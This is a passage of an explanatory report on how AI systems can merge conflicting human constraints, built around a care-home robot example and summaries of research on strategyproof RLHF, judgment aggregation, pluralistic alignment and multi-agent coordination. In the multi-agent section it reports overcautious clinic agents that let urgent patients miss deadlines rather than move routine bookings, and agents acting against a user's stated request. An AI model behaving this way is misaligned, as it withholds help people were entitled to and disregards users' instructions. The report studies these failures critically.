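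The strongest recent result is in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025), which studies *k* annotators whose rewards are weighted sums of known features, and a developer who wants the highest average reward. In one example, the first of two people values only feature 1 and the second values only feature 2. Action A provides ½ of each feature, and action B provides ¾ of feature 1 and none of feature 2. If both people are honest, A wins with a total of 1 against ¾. If the first person claims to dislike feature 2 as much as they like feature 1, A's total falls to ½ and B wins. The first person's true reward then rises from ½ to ¾, and the second person's falls from ½ to 0.

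In the worst case, a single liar can reduce the average reward to almost zero under an existing method by exaggerating about a feature that nobody cares about. Ruling out lies completely can also greatly reduce the average reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategy-proof method can end up with as little as 1/*k* of the best possible average, where *k* is the number of annotators, so ten annotators could get only 10%. Their proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which only a dictatorship is strategy-proof when there are three or more possible winners.

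As a compromise, they propose estimating each person's weights and taking the median for each feature. When the four friends rate car safety 7, 3, 3 and 1, the mean is 3.5, so a friend who honestly rates it 3 can claim 1 and bring the mean down to exactly 3. The median is already 3, and none of the friends can move it closer to their true rating by lying. With estimated weights, this protection is only approximate, but the possible gain from lying shrinks as each person provides more comparisons.

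This guarantee requires that the agent can adjust the average amount of each feature independently, an assumption that suits many robot tasks poorly. For example, a robot that must either enter or film cannot reduce both to zero, so a vote on one affects the other.

### What merging costs to compute

The simplest way to merge is to score every plan, but each extra feature doubles the number of plans. At a million plans per second, the time grows like this:

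| Features | Plans | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about a million | 1 second |
| 30 | about a billion | 18 minutes |
| 40 | about a trillion | 13 days |
| 60 | about a quintillion | 36,500 years |

A program can often avoid listing the plans by working with the formulas. To classify how hard this is, researchers study the problem of deciding whether every merged plan has some property, such as keeping the robot outside. A problem is in *P* if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. It is in *NP* if a "yes" answer has a proof that is quick to check. For example, it may be hard to find a plan that satisfies a list of formulas, but checking one is easy. A problem is in *coNP* if a "no" answer has a proof that is quick to check.

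Harder classes describe how many NP questions a program needs answered. For the sum rule with ten people and twenty features, the lowest total lies between 0 and 200. The program can find it with eight questions by repeatedly halving the range, each time checking whether some plan scores at or below the midpoint. It then needs one more question about the property. Under Gmin, the program has to find the list's entries one at a time, which takes far more questions.

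| Rule | Class | Questions with ten people and twenty features |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes with a quota, or premises first | P | none |
| Fixed quota on whole plans | coBH(3), a fixed combination of NP and coNP questions | 3 |
| Largest quota | Θ₂ᵖ, where the number of questions grows only logarithmically | 5 |
| Sum, Hamming distance | Θ₂ᵖ | 9 |
| Gmin, Hamming distance | Δ₂ᵖ, where the number of questions can grow polynomially | 51 |
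| Some rules based on consistent subsets | Π₂ᵖ-hard, a level above the others | no manageable number known |

The results for voting and the sum rule come from *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014), and the rest from Everaere and colleagues' *Disjunctive Merging*. The counts of questions were calculated for this report as illustrations. The complexity classes describe the hardest cases, which may be rare. Programs called SAT solvers answer NP questions and routinely handle engineering problems with many thousands of yes/no variables, though they fail on some artificial puzzles with a few hundred. A solver can therefore probably handle a home with forty features, even if listing every plan is infeasible.

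Everaere and colleagues suggest that a manipulable rule might be harmless if a successful lie is hard to compute. Under the sum rule, this gives little protection, because Chloe can find out whether a lie would help on the drastic indexes by trying only the two plans she accepts.

### Shortcuts

Under the sum rule, the program can merge unconnected groups of features separately without changing the result. If twenty features fall into four groups of five, and neither the integrity constraint nor anyone's limits link different groups, the program scores 4 × 32 = 128 partial plans instead of about a million full ones. A single limit, such as Dev's ban on filming inside the room, can link two groups, and the program must then merge them together.

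Another shortcut is to consider only what people have submitted. When each person submits one complete set of judgments, the *average-voter rule* picks the submitted set with the lowest total distance to all the others. When each person has a set of acceptable plans instead, the program can limit scoring to plans that at least one person accepts. If these are the demonstrated plans, ten people with forty recordings each supply at most 400 candidates, however many features there are.

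The shortcut can miss the lowest possible total, but if the integrity constraint allows everything people accept, the triangle inequality guarantees that the chosen plan's total is less than twice the lowest. The total can come close to that limit. Suppose ten carers each accept only one plan, and each plan contains a different single intrusion. A plan with no intrusions differs from each carer's plan by one feature, for a total of 10, while any of the submitted plans has a total of 18.

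The shortcut misses that compromise, which may be an advantage for constraints, because all ten carers reject the compromise and the shortcut never returns a plan that nobody accepts. When the care-home robot has to enter, the full sum rule returns plans 100 and 101, while the shortcut returns only 100, which Ben accepts.

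## When no single merged set is acceptable

No plan in the care-home table satisfies all of Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's limits, so any plan that a rule returns for them will break at least one. Sometimes the designer can defend the breach, for instance because the limit is minor. When the breach can't be defended, the designer has to give up on a single merged set.

In *Mission Impossible*, Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) think designers should give up on a single merged set much sooner. They argue that no single policy for a language model can suit groups with different moral views, however much data or computing power the developers have.

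### When disagreement rules out a single policy

Habib and colleagues give each group *g* a function *M*_g(*c*, *a*), which is 1 if the group finds action *a* acceptable in context *c* and 0 if not. This amounts to an acceptable set for each context, with groups in place of demonstrators. A policy π achieves *universal moral alignment* in a context if every group accepts every action it might take there:

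π(*a* given *c*) > 0 implies *M*_g(*c*, *a*) = 1, for every group *g*

The argument that this is impossible has three assumptions:

1. Each group judges by an internally consistent standard.
2. In some context, one group accepts an action that another rejects.
3. The policy has to give a substantive response and cannot satisfy everyone merely by refusing to act.

The conclusion does not follow from these assumptions. Suppose one group accepts *x* and *y*, and another accepts *y* and *z*. They disagree about both *x* and *z*, but a policy that always chooses *y* suits them both. Similarly, Ana and Chloe disagree about plans 000 and 011 but both accept 001. In stating their conclusion, Habib and colleagues describe the groups' standards as "irreconcilably disjoint" in some contexts, which is a much stronger condition than the second assumption. The proof needs a context in which no action is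 acceptable to every group. Ana, Ben and Chloe meet that condition, so the conclusion is correct for them.

The third assumption's wording also differs from its formula. The formula requires only that at least one group accept each action the policy might take, which is the disjunction postulate from belief merging. The formula does not exclude inaction, since Ana accepts plan 000, in which the robot does nothing.

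#### Strictly disjoint demands

Habib and colleagues then consider *N* groups that each accept only a single, different action. Eva, Farid and Grace, who each permit a different way to check on the resident, are an example with *N* = 3. According to the paper, maximising welfare leads to a policy that takes each action with probability 1/*N* and so satisfies nobody.

Maximising total welfare does not require the uniform policy, since every policy again has the same total, including one that always enters and satisfies Eva completely. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which the paper cites here, is about manipulation and does not imply equal probabilities. A designer gets the uniform policy by also requiring equal treatment. The result is still a useful warning, because several of the fair methods for whole policies select that policy.

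A softer version lets each group rate actions from 0 to 1. Each group gives its favourite action 1 and every other action a low rating ε, and is satisfied if the policy's average rating is at least τ. Under the uniform policy, every group's average is

ε + (1 − ε)/*N*

If all groups have the same τ, dividing choices equally among all their favourites fails every group once *N* exceeds (1 − ε)/(τ − ε). With ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.4, the limit is three groups. Four groups would each get an average of 0.325, which is below τ. A policy that divides its choices equally among only three of the four favourites gives those three groups 0.4 each and leaves the fourth with 0.1. The designer can therefore fail all four groups equally or fail one badly, and this calculation doesn't determine which is better.

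Universal alignment can still be possible when a single group has such sharp preferences, because everyone else may accept the one action that group insists on. Habib and colleagues are therefore also wrong to state that one such group is enough to make it impossible.

Their practical advice is better than their proof. They want developers to test what a system does when no answer suits everyone, including whether it keeps overriding the same minority or hides the conflict. They also recommend asking people which options they approve and which they would veto, instead of only asking which of two options is better. A designer who has a profile of acceptable sets already has this kind of data, and can check whether any set is acceptable to everyone instead of assuming that none is.

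### Keeping several sets of constraints

If the overlap is empty, the designer can keep a separate set of constraints for each person or group, as MMICRL does for types of demonstrator. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues developed a way to decide how many sets a society needs (*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, 2025). They assume that people agree on what each value means but differ in how much weight they give it. For example, people would agree on which of two train journeys is more comfortable but differ in how much comfort matters to them. The method learns the shared meanings, a small number of weightings, and which weighting fits each person.

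It balances two measures. *Representativeness* is the average share of a person's choices that their assigned weighting predicts correctly. *Conciseness* is how often the two most similar weightings disagree, so it discourages separate groups whose weightings rarely disagree.

The data came from 388 train travellers in Switzerland, who each chose between two routes nine times. A single weighting, based almost entirely on comfort, predicted 80.7% of their choices. Two weightings predicted 81.5% and three predicted 84.5%. With three, roughly 262 people cared mainly about comfort, 88 about time and 38 about cost. Business travellers were more than twice as common in the time group as in the whole sample, although the method did not use trip purpose.

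Using three weightings instead of one gave about one more correct prediction for every three travellers. Yet any two of the three disagreed on at least 43% of the choices. A single model can therefore look adequate on average while representing a minority's priorities badly.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to tasks with many steps. Its method learns a policy for each group while continuing to collect people's comparisons of examples of the behaviour it is learning. The researchers have so far tested it only on simulated people.

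| Simulated task | People | True weightings | Groups found | Judgments predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters balancing professional practice against rescue at any cost | 15 | 5 | 4 or 5 | 96.8% |
| A car balancing arrival, pedestrian safety and comfort | 28 | 14 | 4 to 6 | 90.8% |

The older method predicted 91.5% of the firefighters' judgments, but the policies trained on what it learned were incompetent. Constraints learned from comparisons can match most of a person's judgments about recorded behaviour and still guide a robot badly, because the robot will do things that were not in the recordings. Even the new method sometimes learned different weightings for two groups and then gave both the same policy.

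Both methods describe people by weights, which cannot express a firm limit, so the designer would have to store Ana's ban on filming separately.

#### How far each person will concede

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues group people using each person's value system and *confidence bound*, the largest concession that person will accept. The method links two people if the distance between their value systems is below both of their bounds. In each round, each person's value system moves towards those of the people they are linked to, with a pull back towards its original position that weakens over time. Links form and break as the distances change, and each group that remains connected ends up with one agreement.

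In the Dutch energy survey, the researchers set the same bound for every participant, based on the distances between pairs of people. The number of groups depended heavily on it:

| Bound | Dutch participants | European countries |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of pairs are closer than this | 45 groups | 11 groups |
| Half of pairs are closer | 8 groups | 2 groups |
| Three quarters of pairs are closer | 3 groups | 1 group |
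| The largest distance between any pair | 1 group | not tested |

With the strictest bound, many of the 45 Dutch groups had only one member. The 36 European countries split into a more religious group, mostly in the east but including Italy and Portugal, and a more permissive one, mostly in the west. Even two agreements left a considerably smaller gap between the best-served and worst-served countries than the single agreements that ℓp-regression produces.

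A real application would need to ask people for their bounds and check each final agreement against the members' original views, which the procedure doesn't do. The researchers define an acceptable agreement as one within each member's bound of that person's original view, but the procedure compares people's current positions, which have already moved. Suppose five carers want top speeds of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 km/h, differ on nothing else, and will each concede up to 1.2 km/h. Each carer links to the next, so all five draw together and agree on 3 km/h. The strictest carer has then moved by 2 km/h, which exceeds their bound.

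Separate agreements are useful only if the agent can apply them separately. In the eight-group version of the Dutch survey, one group's favourite policy was to make the municipality a supplier of sustainable energy for the whole country, and another group liked that policy least. The municipality cannot follow both groups' preferences on this policy. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest using different policies in different areas, which would work only if people who agree tend to live near each other.

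### An agent for each person

Another way to avoid merging is to give everyone their own agent. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider little lost by doing so when each system has little effect on other people. But agents often share something, such as a budget, a calendar or a room, which makes this approach difficult.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) introduces 77 scenarios in which several users' requests compete for a shared resource. In each, it compares a single coordinator serving all the users with a team of agents, one per user, that can exchange messages. The table shows the results for two of Anthropic's models.

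| Shared resource | Measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release queue | Share of the best feasible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

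In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the teams.

The teams failed in different ways. As the groups sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Among the personal assistants, the request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent had not yet read it. In most episodes, at least one agent also made a change that went against the request. Communication did not reliably help. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better when they could not message each other and relied on the shared patient notes.

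Separate agents may also all make the same mistake. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 GPT agents a routing tip and warned them that others might follow it. The agents then crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. In mixed groups of 15 agents and five people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44.

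Better instructions fixed much of the damage in Paliskara and colleagues' tests. Clinic teams outperformed the coordinator once every agent had a rule to offer urgent patients only same-day visits, along with instructions to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call. Their success rate rose to 95.3% with Opus 5 and 91.8% with Sonnet 5. In the release queue, teams of Opus 5 agents did about as well as the coordinator or better when they knew the manager's order of priority. For the personal assistants, blocking each order until the agent had read its messages helped most.

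Apart from the message check, these repairs work because somebody has already decided what matters most. The researchers could decide this because their scenarios had a best outcome and left room for compromise. But in the care home, Ana, Ben and Chloe disagree about what matters most. Giving each of them a robot would not settle the disagreement, because Ana objects to filming in the resident's room whoever owns the camera.

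### Asking instead of deciding

An agent that cannot defend any plan can ask a person, but it must first recognise that it should not decide alone. Language models have been bad at this. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave nine models hypothetical choices that earlier researchers had given to people. Each choice was between two patients who needed the same kidney and differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents.

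Across 14 such choices, 17% of the people's answers went against the majority, while the figure for each model was between 0.2% and 6%. When the options included flipping a coin, people regularly chose it and most models almost never did. Rewording the option as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

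Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, including decisions to flip the coin. Before training, none of these models chose the coin. Afterwards they often did, but mostly in the wrong cases. More than 60% of their undecided answers were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person was undecided.

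An agent with a profile of acceptable sets can decide when to stop without judging how difficult a choice feels. It can stop if the overlap is empty, if every remaining plan breaks a limit the home has classed as grave, or if the result depends on a ban that the recordings barely support. It should apply these tests before it runs a merging operator, since most operators return a plan even when no one can defend it.

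If the robot chooses at random between 001 and 100, it breaks either Ben's limits or Ana's and Chloe's without asking any of them, and nobody has taken responsibility for the choice. Choosing at random is defensible when people have agreed to it in advance, or when their claims really are equal.

Asking also moves the decision to someone else without resolving the disagreement. If the robot calls the duty nurse, the nurse has to override somebody too. But the nurse can see whether the resident is unwell this evening, can talk to the carers and is accountable for the decision. The person answering needs the authority to decide and must answer before the delay does harm. The robot also needs something acceptable to do in the meantime.

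The robot should ask the nurse as narrow a question as possible, such as "Ana and Chloe want me outside, Ben wants me to go in, and nobody needs the camera on. May I go in?" The nurse then has only one decision to make. If the robot just asks "What should I do?", the nurse has to merge three sets of constraints on the spot. The home should record whether the answer applies only to that evening or to every similar evening, because otherwise the robot may treat an exception as a rule.

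### Doing nothing is also a plan

In the care home, a robot that does nothing until people agree favors Ana's position, even if its designer chose inaction only because it seemed safest. Doing nothing is plan 000, which Ana accepts. Ben rejects it because nobody visits the resident, and Chloe rejects it because nobody hears about a refused dose.

A cautious refusal can be harmful. In the clinic experiment, the calendar was full, so an agent could get an urgent patient seen in time only by moving a routine appointment. Agents that avoided disturbing the routine patient let the urgent one miss a deadline. When Sonnet 5's agents missed a deadline, they had usually offered an alternative, such as a waiting list, self-care advice or the emergency department. They did this for 53% of the missed patients when each patient gave all the information in one call, and for 78% when the information arrived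 over several calls. Opus 5's agents more often booked a later day.

A default also gives anyone who prefers it to the agreed plan a reason to exaggerate their limits. Suppose only Ana and Chloe have set limits, and the robot follows 001, the one plan they both accept. If Ana slightly prefers 000, the plan of doing nothing, she can show only that plan. No plan is then acceptable to both, so the robot defaults to doing nothing, as Ana wanted.

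The designer can deal with both problems by listing the fallback as a plan and asking everyone about it before it is needed. Handing the tablets to a nurse is a better fallback than doing nothing, because the resident still gets a visit and someone learns of a refusal. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all accept it, they have a plan in common. If one of them rejects it, perhaps because the night nurse already has forty residents, it needs the same justification as any other plan. In some tasks even a pause does damage, so a robot should not start them until people have settled how it may stop.

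### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the aim of merging people's preferences. On their *contractualist* view, an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role and that the people affected have negotiated and could justify to one another. For example, a driverless car should follow the rules of the road, not an average of how its passengers and other drivers would like it to behave.

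Preferences are poor evidence of what people may reasonably demand. Most users might say they would enjoy a program that can generate copyrighted stories, but this does not settle whether the program should generate them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders could have a veto, because respecting other people includes taking their claims seriously. Norms also don't require a common scale of harm, since people can accept a rule about filming without ranking every possible outcome.

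In the care home, this changes whose views count on each question. The resident has the strongest claim over filming in the bedroom. Whoever is responsible for medication has a strong claim over reports, and concealing a refused dose would be hard to justify. The home could adopt two norms: no filming without the resident's consent, and a report of every refused dose. If it does and the resident does not consent to filming, only 001 and 101 remain, and the only open question is whether the robot may enter.

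The norms also give less weight to Ben's recordings, which show him never reporting a refusal. That may be right, because in a negotiation the others would ask him why. They could change the norm if he had a good reason, such as a nurse who already checks every dose at midnight. Otherwise, the home would not have to treat his habit as a constraint.

People may not agree on which constraints to adopt. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that a system can follow norms that people *would* agree to, which avoids negotiating every case. They add that agreeing on principles should be far easier than agreeing on how to compare everyone's preferences, so a method that adds up preferences faces more conflict. They accept that disagreement is dangerous when one party's system does substantial harm to others, but expect people to negotiate at least minimal safety standards.

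The best reply is that somebody still has to work out what people would hypothetically agree to. If a designer decides that Ben would give way on reporting, the designer is also using a merging rule, which Ben may find harder to inspect than a quota. Real negotiations can also fail. If the carers vote on the norms, the impossibility theorems for logically connected questions apply to that vote too, and a person who is outvoted on a norm may be no better off than an outvoted demonstrator.

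In practice, the two approaches fit together better than either side's arguments suggest. Norms that the home can justify to everyone, including the resident, can serve as integrity constraints. A merging rule can then handle the questions those norms don't settle, where much less is at stake.

### One robot for three people

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe work different evenings, and the robot follows the limits of whoever is on duty. Each carer then sees only plans they accept. Filming earns a point, so the robot chooses 110 on Ben's evenings and 011 on Chloe's. It therefore films on two evenings out of three, although neither Ben nor Chloe cares whether the camera is on. Ana's objection to filming, which nobody opposes, protects the resident only on Ana's evenings.

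The designer can avoid this by personalising only the limits that conflict. If Ana's ban on filming applies every evening, 100 is still acceptable to Ben and 001 to Chloe, so nobody loses their last acceptable plan.

This rota would not work for reporting, because staff would hear about a refused dose on Chloe's evenings but never on Ben's. If the record showed no refusal, a doctor could not tell whether the resident had taken the tablets or had refused them on one of Ben's evenings. The home needs the same rule every evening, and if that rule requires reports, no plan is acceptable to Ben, even on his own shift.

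Only entry could still vary, but the carer's shift is a poor reason to vary it, because the resident lives with the result every night and may want a visit on some evenings and privacy on others. If the resident can come to the door, the robot can follow 001, which suits Ana and Chloe. If the resident cannot get up, the only remaining plan is 101, which all three carers reject, so the robot should hand the round to a nurse unless the carers have agreed to an exception. When all three carers are on duty, the robot cannot switch to a personal version for each of them, because it is either in the room or outside it.
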